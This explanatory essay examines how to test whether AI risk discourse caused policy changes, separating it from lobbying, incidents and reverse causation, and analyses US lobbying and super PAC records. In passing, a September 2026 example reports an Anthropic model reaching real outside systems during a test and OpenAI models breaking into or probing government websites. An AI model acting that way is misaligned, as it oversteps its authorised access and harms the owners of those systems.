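# Separating the effects of AI risk talk on policy from lobbying, incidents and reverse causation

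## What it would mean for AI risk talk to have changed policy

AI risk talk, also called AI risk discourse, is public speech about the dangers of artificial intelligence in news stories, speeches, open letters, testimony to legislatures and social media posts. Some of it concerns harms that have already happened, such as deepfakes and discrimination by software, and some concerns the loss of human control over AI or human extinction. Both the talk and the number of official acts on AI have grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many people believe that the talk produced some of the acts. This is hard to test because lobbying, political spending, AI incidents and new model releases all grew over the same years, and the politicians and executives who shape policy do much of the talking.

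### One claim, restated so that it can be tested

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Half a year later, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It added that "since then" the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had convened emergency meetings. The institute did not say that the letter had caused these events. Its president, Max Tegmark, came closer to claiming this when Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked him what the letter had done. Tegmark replied that it had exploded into the public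 sphere, and "You started getting hearings in the Senate."

Nobody can test that remark as it stands. A testable version has to name the talk, the speaker, the policy outcome (the dated official act that the claim tries to explain), the period, and the situation with which to compare what happened. For Tegmark's remark it could run like this:

> The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, together with the news coverage of it, caused the US Senate to hold more hearings on AI in the following six months than it would have held without the letter. This comparison assumes that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the senators' own plans would have been the same either way.

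The letter cannot have started the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's 2023 series of hearings on AI, which is awkward for Tegmark. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the record of a hearing on the "risks and opportunities" of AI held on 8 March, two weeks before the letter. Its *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024) records that the chairman, Gary Peters, opened a hearing in September by calling it the third in a series that had begun in March and continued in May. He added that in the previous Congress he had already written a law on training the officials who buy AI.

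It may still have started others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress that May, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings afterwards. Some of these might not have taken place without the letter. To settle the matter, a person would have to find out which of those hearings the committees would have held anyway.

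### Hearings, bills and laws can give different answers

On the web page where the institute listed its hearings and meetings, one of the letter's signatories, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained, "No new laws have passed." He and Tegmark could both be right, because a burst of attention might well lead to hearings and bills but no new laws. A committee chairman can call a hearing and a single legislator can introduce a bill, but a law usually needs majorities in two chambers and an executive's signature, and its opponents get a chance to stop it at each step.

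The federal record fits that pattern. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of an annual statistical report on AI, counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, but 25 federal AI laws in the whole decade from 2016 to 2025. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published later that month, warnings of an existential threat were unlikely to move Congress before the November elections.

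In the states, the size of the apparent effect depends on whether the outcome is bills introduced or laws enacted. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislative tracker MultiState.ai, reports that AI bills introduced rose from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025, an increase of 91 percent, while laws enacted rose from 99 to 144, an increase of 45 percent. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 introductions for 2026.

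The choice of tracker also matters. MultiState.ai lists 99 state laws for 2024, while the previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* lists 131. Stanford HAI includes a state law only if its final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". The newer edition lists 150 laws for 2025, which implies growth of about 15 percent, a third of the rate in MultiState.ai's figures. Any explanation of "the growth in AI laws" should therefore start from a single list and use it throughout.

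What the laws do also matters. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) started from an earlier MultiState.ai count of 136 laws out of 1,136 bills in 2025 and found that only 26 of the laws directly regulated AI companies. Other laws deal with a single product. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reported that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had enacted laws that year on companion chatbots (which act as a user's friend or partner) or similar laws. Such laws are weak evidence that warnings of extinction changed policy. A simple count also combines laws that push in opposite directions, such as Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which limits the state's power to restrict computing, and California's law on safety disclosures by large AI developers. Testing whether risk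 talk made policy stricter therefore requires a measure of strictness.

### The counterfactual and the assumptions behind it

A testable sentence compares actual policy with a *counterfactual*, which is what policy would have been if the talk had been different and everything not caused by the talk had stayed the same. The counterfactual for the pause letter still includes OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a little earlier in March 2023, because the letter didn't cause it. Opinion polls could differ, however, because the letter may have affected them.

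Nobody can observe what the Senate would have done in 2023 without the letter, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the Senate of the year before or another country's legislature. *Identification* is the set of assumptions under which the stand-in reveals a causal effect and not only a correlation. For example, a researcher who attributes the jump from 18 witnesses to 131 to risk talk must assume that nothing else that fills hearings changed between 2022 and 2023. That assumption is false, since generative AI tools went mainstream in late 2022, and Stanford HAI itself linked the growth to this. Counting the witnesses more carefully or adding the House subcommittees one by one would not help, because neither would make the assumption true.

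Warnings, incidents and policy decisions can all fall within a single month, as *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned that month with a warning about existential risk that went viral. The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed government websites, and paused training of its most capable ones. On 29 September, President Donald Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the main AI companies.

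To judge whether the warnings brought about the accord, we would need to know whether it would have happened with the break-ins but without the resignation letter and the essay. Monthly data cannot separate these effects because all of these events fall in September 2026. Other official acts that month give mixed evidence of the warnings' influence. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and early in the month California's governor signed laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors. The California legislature had to pass those bills before he could sign them, so Coxon's resignation came too late to explain their passage, though it could have affected his decision to sign.

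### A causal graph of talk and policy

In a causal graph, each node is a factor and each arrow means that changes in one factor cause changes in another. Six nodes are enough here: AI risk talk, lobbying and spending, incidents and capability releases, officials' and executives' prior intentions, public opinion, and policy. The list below gives an example for each arrow.

| Arrow | Example |
|---|---|
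| Talk → policy | A legislator reads an open letter and drafts a bill |
| Talk → public opinion | Coverage of a warning raises the share of voters who worry about AI |
| Public opinion → policy | A governor signs a bill because voters want it |
| Talk → lobbying and spending | Alarm makes regulation look likely, and companies hire lobbyists |
| Lobbying and spending → policy | Lobbyists persuade a committee to drop a clause |
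| Lobbying and spending → talk | An interest group pays for advertisements about AI risk |
| Incidents and releases → talk | A new model prompts an open letter |
| Incidents and releases → policy | An agency tightens its rules after an AI agent breaks into its website |
| Incidents and releases → lobbying and spending | A successful product gives a company more to protect |
| Talk → incidents and releases | A company slows development after public warnings |
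| Prior intentions → talk | A minister who plans a new agency gives speeches about the danger |
| Prior intentions → policy | The minister founds the agency |
| Prior intentions → lobbying and spending | News of a planned bill brings lobbyists to the sponsor's office |
| Policy → later talk | A hearing produces testimony and headlines |

Some of these arrows form loops, as when talk leads to a hearing and the hearing leads to more talk. Dating each event removes the loops, because later events can't cause earlier ones. Talk in March can cause a hearing in May, which can cause more talk in June, but the talk in June can't have caused the hearing. The policy outcome therefore needs a date, and yearly totals are poorly suited to this question because they don't show the order of events within a year.

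Four of the arrows point to the talk, and people who credit talk with changing policy tend to forget them. Asked why he had wanted a letter, Tegmark said that AI had progressed faster than many experts expected and that GPT-4 had arrived decades earlier than they had predicted. By his account, a capability release caused the talk. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) argued that the letter had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears" and described worried voters, White House commitments and hurrying regulators. But the same article recalled that GPT-4 was "recently released" at the time of the letter, so voters and regulators could have been reacting to the model rather than to the letter.

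The effect of policy intentions on risk talk is harder to see, because intentions leave few records. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the world's first AI safety institute. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reported that he quoted a statement by AI experts that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May, days before the experts published their statement. Dazed quoted the joint statement from that meeting, in which they named "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, so Sunak and leading signatories were already using this language with each other. His quoting the experts is equally consistent with their statement having persuaded him and with it having given him a good line for something he already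 meant to do.

*Reverse causation* occurs when policy activity produces AI risk talk. A legislative hearing, for example, is a policy outcome, but the testimony given there is also AI risk talk. When Altman testified, the hearing added to both measures. A study that counts hearings as policy and testimony as talk will therefore find a correlation even if talk has never influenced a politician. The remedy is to exclude from the measure of talk anything that the policy outcome itself generates.

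### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a researcher should hold some other factor fixed ("control for" it) depends on where it stands in the graph.

A *confounder* causes both the talk and the policy, which makes them move together even if neither causes the other. The release of GPT-4 is a confounder if it prompted the pause letter and separately made senators want hearings. Prior intentions are another confounder. Controlling for a confounder removes the false association it would otherwise add to the estimate.

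A *mediator* is something that the talk affects and that in turn changes policy, such as public opinion. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of how coverage of AI risks differs between countries and political leanings, draws on older communication research in which news media set the agenda and influence what the public thinks. If the pause letter worried voters and their worry influenced the White House, a study that controls for polls will underestimate the letter's effect because it leaves out the part that came through public opinion.

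A *collider* is something that two other factors both cause, and controlling for it creates a false association between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four equally common kinds of AI bill: those with both risk talk and heavy lobbying against them, those with only talk, those with only lobbying, and those with neither. Every bill that is lobbied against fails, every other bill passes, and talk has no effect. Half of the bills with talk pass, and so do half of the bills without it. Now a researcher collects "notable AI bills" from newspapers, which cover a bill only if it has attracted talk or lobbying, so the bills with neither drop out. Half of the notable bills with talk still pass, but the notable bills without talk were all lobbied against, so they all fail. Talk now appears to raise a bill's chance of passing from zero to 50 percent. Collecting only the bills that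 made the news had the same effect as controlling for news coverage, even though the researcher never ran a regression or chose a control variable.

The same kind of factor can be a confounder at one time and a mediator at another. If a product launch prompts lobbying in January, that lobbying can be a confounder for risk talk in February, but any lobbying that the February talk prompts is a mediator. Model releases are normally confounders. However, on the day the essay came out, Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to slow development, so later release dates may partly be a result of the talk.

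### What an omitted factor does to an estimate

Most studies of this kind use regression, which fits a line relating the outcome to the talk. When the regression leaves out a confounder, a short formula gives the error:

> estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted factor on policy × its association with the talk)

The association is how much the omitted factor rises, on average, for each extra unit of talk. If the regression includes other controls, the association is measured with those held fixed.

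The following numbers are invented. In an imaginary legislature, committees hold one routine hearing a month and two more for every major AI release. They pay no attention to the press, so the true effect of AI risk talk on hearings is zero. However, journalists write more about AI risk when there are major releases.

| Month | Articles on AI risk | Major releases | Hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 0 | 1 |
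| February | 400 | 1 | 3 |
| March | 600 | 1 | 3 |
| April | 800 | 2 | 5 |

A regression of hearings on articles alone finds 0.6 extra hearings for every 100 extra articles. The formula accounts for all of it. Articles themselves add 0 hearings, each release adds 2, and months with 100 more articles have on average 0.3 more releases, so the regression gives 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The line also fits well, with articles "explaining" 90 percent of the variation in hearings. A campaigner who believed it would expect 500 more articles to produce three more hearings, when they would produce none. The error is visible in February and March, which had the same number of releases and hearings even though March had 50 percent more articles.

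Forty years of such months would give the same 0.6 with a smaller margin of error, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

The error can also hide a real effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 extra articles lead legislators to add 0.5 strict clauses to a bill, that each extra lobbyist gets 0.1 removed, and that months with 100 more articles have 5 more lobbyists at work. The regression estimate would be 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 0, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that risk talk does nothing.

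### Total and direct effects

Whether that zero is a mistake depends on why companies hired the lobbyists, since the data and the arithmetic are the same either way. If a product launch prompted both the hiring and the articles, lobbying is a confounder and the zero is wrong, because the talk added half a clause. If companies hired lobbyists because the articles frightened them, lobbying is a mediator and the zero is right, because the talk added half a clause but also provoked the lobbying that removed it.

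The *total effect* of talk is its whole effect on policy, including any effect it has by changing public opinion or provoking lobbying. Its *direct effect* is the effect it has when public opinion and lobbying are held fixed. In the example where the articles brought in the lobbyists, the total effect is zero and the direct effect is 0.5 clauses.

A foundation deciding whether to fund a campaign wants the total effect, since it can't stop opponents from responding. A political scientist who wants to know whether legislators listen to warnings, apart from what voters and lobbyists tell them, wants the direct effect. The direct effect is harder to estimate because holding lobbying fixed is safe only if nothing unmeasured affects both lobbying and policy, and a senator's unannounced plan for a bill affects both. Many arguments about whether risk talk "works" are between people who mean different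 effects, so anyone making a testable claim should specify which one they mean.

### The amount of talk and its framing

All the examples so far treat talk as a quantity, such as the number of articles or speeches. But that number doesn't distinguish articles about extinction from articles about biased hiring software, which may push policy in different directions.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes a claim of this kind, nearly the reverse of Tegmark's. It argues that in 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act threatened the industry's profits. In its account, executives then shifted attention to the end of civilisation, which made present harms look small and the companies look like the only people able to handle the technology. Its evidence is the order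 of events. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

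As evidence, this has the same weakness as the institute's list of hearings. It shows only that one thing came after another, while ChatGPT, the lobbying and the Commission's own wishes were all present throughout. Kayser-Bril concedes that executives are less likely to have secretly agreed on a story than to have seen that it worked and kept telling it.

Academic work supports the claim that the frame mattered, but not that it weakened regulation. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concluded that the United Kingdom changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a frame of threat to humanity. In Cheung's account, the public release of generative models spurred the fears, so the right counterfactual is a United Kingdom with the same models and calmer talk about them. Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied EU policy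 documents and media articles from around the arrival of ChatGPT and the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing resources, and education, which is a reason not to assume that the talk of those years was mostly about extinction.

The effect of the *amount* of talk is the difference more talk makes when the mix of subjects stays the same, and the effect of its *framing* is the difference a new mix makes when the amount stays the same. These effects can have opposite signs. For example, the volume of warnings in 2023 could have led to more hearings while their framing steered the hearings away from discrimination. In testable form, Kayser-Bril's claim is that the AI Act would have contained stricter clauses on present harms if executives had talked about AI just as much in 2023 but less about extinction. Counts of articles and laws could not support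 or refute this, so a researcher would have to code each statement by speaker, date and subject, and follow individual clauses through the drafts of the Act.

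## What lobbying and political spending records show about AI

Lobbying can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on what prompted it, and in either case a researcher needs to measure it. In the United States, most of the data come from two public sources: the quarterly reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), and the accounts that political committees file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These records give good information about who paid but little about what the payer wanted.

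### Who has to file and what they report

A lobbying firm must register a client once it earns more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025, and officials adjust them for inflation every four years. A person counts as a client's lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Filings therefore don't have to name a chief executive who phones a few senators.

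Each registrant then files a report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of every quarter.

| Field | What the filer reports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | The firm or organisation that files, and the client it lobbies for | How much each member of a trade association contributed |
| Amount | A firm's income from the client, or an organisation's own lobbying expenses, to the nearest $10,000 | How much went to any one issue |
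| Issue code | One or more of about 80 broad subjects, such as taxes or defence | Whether the work concerned AI, which has no code |
| Specific issues | Free text under each code, including any bills | How much time each issue took and, often, what the client wanted |
| Bodies contacted | The House, the Senate and federal agencies | Which legislators or officials, and on what day |
| Lobbyists | Names, with former government posts | How much work each person did |

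Anthropic's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 is typical. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company spent nearly $2 million, listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its issues, and contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. A researcher can't tell from this which senators its lobbyists met.

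Adding companies' reported lobbying expenses to the income reported by outside lobbying firms counts some money twice, because a company's expenses normally include what it pays those firms. A lack of filings is also hard to interpret. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S*, collected lobbying data on 836 large companies and found that 185 had filed nothing between 2008 and 2025. A company with no filings may have stayed out of politics, kept below the reporting thresholds or left the work to its trade association.

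Quarterly reports are also too coarse to answer many questions about timing. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 23 percent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the safety accord all came in September, the last month of that quarter. The extra spending could have started in July, before any of these events, or in the last week of September, in response to them.

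### Why nobody can put a dollar figure on AI lobbying

Lobbyists usually work on several issues for one fee, and they don't have to divide it by issue on the disclosure form. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, examines the report that the lobbying firm West Front Strategies filed for Microsoft for the last quarter of 2024. Microsoft paid $60,000, and the firm listed three lobbyists, one of whom had spent eight years working for Mitch McConnell, the former Senate majority leader.

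The report has three issue sections. One lists AI alongside emerging technologies, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what users post). Another covers antitrust and competition policy, and the third lists two patent bills.

The filing allows several estimates of how much Microsoft paid this firm to lobby on AI. Counting the whole fee gives $60,000. Dividing it equally among the ten subjects gives $6,000. Dividing it equally among the three sections, and then among the seven subjects in the first, gives about $2,900. The highest estimate is 21 times the lowest, and the filing gives no reason to prefer any of them. The true amount could be lower still, since the lobbyists may have mentioned AI only once in passing. The antitrust section might also concern AI companies, as cainhillier pointed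 out, but a search that included every antitrust filing would bring in a lot of unrelated work.

The amount is safest to use as an upper limit. For example, a researcher can say that West Front Strategies received at most $60,000 that quarter for lobbying on AI for Microsoft.

### Counting AI lobbyists

Because lobbying spending can't be divided by issue, many analysts count lobbyists instead. For *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted AI lobbyists by searching House filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They then divided that count by the total number of federal lobbyists, taken from the research group OpenSecrets.

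| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI issues | All federal lobbyists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11,530 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 12,189 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% |

The number of AI lobbyists rose 168 percent from 2022 to 2025. To measure activity, Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so that a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. A count of people doesn't change when a lobbyist takes on more AI clients. The number of pairings rose 265 percent, from 1,672 to 6,110, and the number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 over the same period.

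Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The total excludes what companies spend on in-house lobbyists. Because lobbying filings don't divide fees by issue, the total must either include the whole fee for work that was only partly about AI or rely on an assumption about AI's share.

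All of these counts can rise when lobbyists merely start using the word "AI". For example, a hospital association that lobbied on "diagnostic software" in 2021 and "AI diagnostic tools" in 2024 would join the count even if its requests had stayed the same. Some of the growth may be relabeling of this kind, because much of it lies outside the technology industry. Software and services companies accounted for only 30 percent of corporate AI lobbying in 2025, and the clients included Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association.

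The table gives a rough idea of how much relabelling is possible. AI lobbyists increased by 2,238 between 2022 and 2025, but federal lobbyists as a whole increased by only 1,036. More than half of the rise therefore happened because lobbyists on other subjects added AI to their reports or were replaced by people who listed it. Some of them surely took on new work, while others may have renamed old work, and the counts don't show how much of each occurred. Relabelling is a problem for a study of AI risk talk because public talk helps make a word fashionable, so it could raise *measured* lobbying without changing anything that lobbyists do.

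Researchers can test for relabelling by taking a fixed group of clients and comparing the text of the first filing in which each used the word "AI" with that of its filing from the previous year. If the earlier filing lists the same bills and agencies but describes the work in older terms, the client relabelled its work.

Keyword searches also miss relevant filings. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that a client who writes "energy infrastructure" may mean data centres. Searches can also return irrelevant filings. In cainhillier's search, "safety" brought in filings about protecting children online, and nearly all the filings on federal preemption from before mid-2025 concerned banks and other financial institutions rather than state AI laws. Definitions also change between reports. Public Citizen's 2024 edition left out data centres, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

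### Company totals up to the third quarter of 2026

Company totals don't depend on keywords, but they include lobbying on issues other than AI. Fortune (2026), citing an analysis by the reform group Issue One, reported that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Meta alone spent $7.1 million. According to Issue One figures relayed by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, Anthropic spent $1.6 million that quarter, Nvidia $1.3 million and OpenAI $1 million.

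Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put its spending a year earlier at $5.8 million and noted that the largest companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, which POGO calculated was 61 percent more than a year before. So lobbying by "the AI industry" grew by 2 percent if Meta represents the industry, or by 61 percent if these three companies do. The three companies seem a better choice for a study of AI policy because AI makes up more of their business, though they have other interests too.

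Even lobbying totals for the same companies differ between sources. POGO's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million together and Nvidia below Anthropic's nearly $2 million. That makes less than $5.2 million for all three. The gap may exist because POGO added the outside firms' reports to the companies' own. As with counts of state AI laws, a researcher should choose one method and use it throughout.

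Issue One found that six large technology and AI companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, including 30 who worked for at least two of the six. Adding up the companies' lists would count those 30 people more than once.

### Coding which side the money is on

POGO reports that some companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to say in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." If one company spends $1 million supporting a strict bill and another spends $1 million opposing it, the total is $2 million, but their efforts may cancel out. A useful measure of spending therefore has to record which side the money supported as well as the amount.

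A 2025 dataset of interest groups' positions on bills shows how to find the sign in the free text of LDA filings. Filers must name any bill they lobbied on, so its makers collected the lines that named bills, about 1.4 million pairs of a bill and a line of text. They kept the lines with words that suggest a position, such as "endorse", "defeat" or "watch", and had the language model GPT-4 sort them into four categories:

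- *Support*: the group wants the bill to pass.
- *Oppose*: it wants the bill to fail.
- *Amend*: it wants the bill changed.
- *Monitor*: it is following the bill.

The makers put lines too vague to classify into a separate category, "Mention". For groups whose text did not show a clear position, they trained a second model to predict it from network data on who else lobbied on the bill, who sponsored it and which legislators the lobbyists used to work for. This model could not reliably recognise requests for amendments, so they merged *Amend* and *Monitor* into one category, *Engage*.

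GPT-4 agreed with human coders on 97 percent of 391 test lines, but the test left out the hard cases because it used only lines that two people had independently labelled the same way. GPT-4 also agreed with 91 percent of 1,182 positions in MapLight, an older hand-made collection. The network model was right 79 percent of the time. It scored only 64 out of 100 for *Oppose*, against about 80 for the other categories, on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The makers kept only this model's most confident predictions, but these still supplied most of the dataset's 279,104 positions.

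Researchers studying stalled AI bills most need to measure opposition, which the model predicts worst. The dataset also stops at the Congress that ended in January 2023, just as the number of AI lobbyists began to climb. To study later AI bills, researchers would have to run the method on newer filings and check a sample by hand.

A company's position on a bill shows whether it wants stricter rules only if the researcher also knows what the bill would do. A company that supports a federal bill to override state AI laws is probably asking for lighter rules, and a company that opposes it may want stricter ones. The researcher therefore has to code the bill as well as the position. For example, a bill could be scored +1 if it would make the rules stricter and −1 if it would loosen them, then multiplied by +1 for support or −1 for opposition. *Amend* is hard to score this way because an amendment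 can strengthen a bill or gut it. The scheme also misses lobbying that keeps a bill from being introduced, and lobbying of agencies about matters such as export controls, where there may be no bill to name.

The makers traced positions over the life of each bill and found that opposition and requests for amendments rose sharply after the floor vote on bills that the president later vetoed. They suspected that opponents saw a last chance, and that growing press coverage had alerted some of them. If press coverage did alert opponents, talk about a bill can prompt lobbying against it. Averaging positions over the bill's whole life would hide this surge.

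A company's public statements also can't replace its filings. Conway and colleagues studied companies' statements on nine divisive issues, such as climate change and abortion, and found little relation between those statements and what the companies spent on lobbying. Companies tended to speak in months when news coverage of an issue peaked, while their lobbying followed the activity of policymakers. AI wasn't among the nine issues, and AI companies have much more at stake in AI policy than most companies have in abortion law, so their statements and lobbying on AI may be more closely related.

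### Two networks on opposite sides of the 2026 elections

Campaign money is a separate variable. Among 218 groups in the bill-position dataset, positions on bills had a correlation of only 0.19 with scores based on campaign contributions (1 would be a perfect match). FEC records are still better than LDA filings in two ways. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, must name the candidate each advertisement supports or opposes, and they must report large outlays within a day or two.

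Two networks of super PACs account for most of the AI money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so a candidate's party doesn't show which network is backing them.

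Adding the political spending of OpenAI's side to that of Anthropic's side produces a large total with little meaning. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combined them in September when it reported that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Combined totals are least meaningful where the two networks opposed each other. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York's 12th District.

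Donations also differ from spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

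Their candidates did badly in the close races. The table shows some of the results that White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* the morning after the vote.

| Network | Race | Spending | General election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Buckhout lost |
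| Public First | Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Public First | Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Public First | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |

The sum for South Carolina was $4.8 million, according to Stan's article. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republicans who lost in the Senate races in Michigan, Maine and Iowa. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina.

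White's overall win-loss count is less useful here because it combines AI with cryptocurrency. The two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races decided by then, spending $74.7 million on those losses. Most of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

Losses by Republicans with AI money behind them don't show that voters rejected the networks' views on AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and these Republicans might have lost just as easily without the money. The spending on Marques and Buckhout came in primaries, and both won their nominations. A high success rate, on the other hand, can overstate a super PAC's influence on elections, because the PAC can back candidates who are certain to win. That support might still earn goodwill from the winners, so the spending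 could influence policy without having influenced any election.

### European and regulatory records

In the European Union, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run a joint Transparency Register, which organisations must join before they can meet commissioners or other senior officials. An entry lists the organisation's goals, its staff and the EU laws it tracks. Organisations that represent commercial interests also report their lobbying costs, but only once a year, as a range, and not broken down by law. The register therefore has the same bundling problem as LDA filings and gives less detail on timing, so it is of little help in finding out whether companies began lobbying on the AI Act before or after the warnings of spring 2023. However, the Commission publishes the dates and subjects of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, information that LDA filings do not contain.

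The direction of a group's lobbying again has to come from another source. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used the position papers that lobby groups publish, and grouped the lobbies by the goals in their register entries. Its researchers checked 200 of the documents they had collected and found that only about a quarter contained a policy position. The rest were documents such as brochures, manuals and forms. Published papers also contain only the positions that a group is willing to state in public.

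American regulators also collect written arguments when they invite comments on a proposed rule. Each comment has a date, an author and a full argument, so researchers can code its position directly. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. They removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files, and studied the remaining 2,664. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

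This counts against the idea that companies use comments to flood regulators with technical material, but it doesn't show which commenters got what they wanted. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their own sample includes only requests that led to a government response, so it would leave out any proposal that lobbying stopped.

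### What no filing shows

Some federal lobbying may go unreported. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained a model to predict from a bill's text whether lobbyists had disclosed working on it. The model was 88 percent accurate for heavily lobbied bills, and it also predicted lobbying on many bills for which nobody had disclosed any. Those bills could have been lobbied without disclosure, but they could equally have attracted no interest and merely resemble lobbied bills, and the model cannot distinguish between the two.

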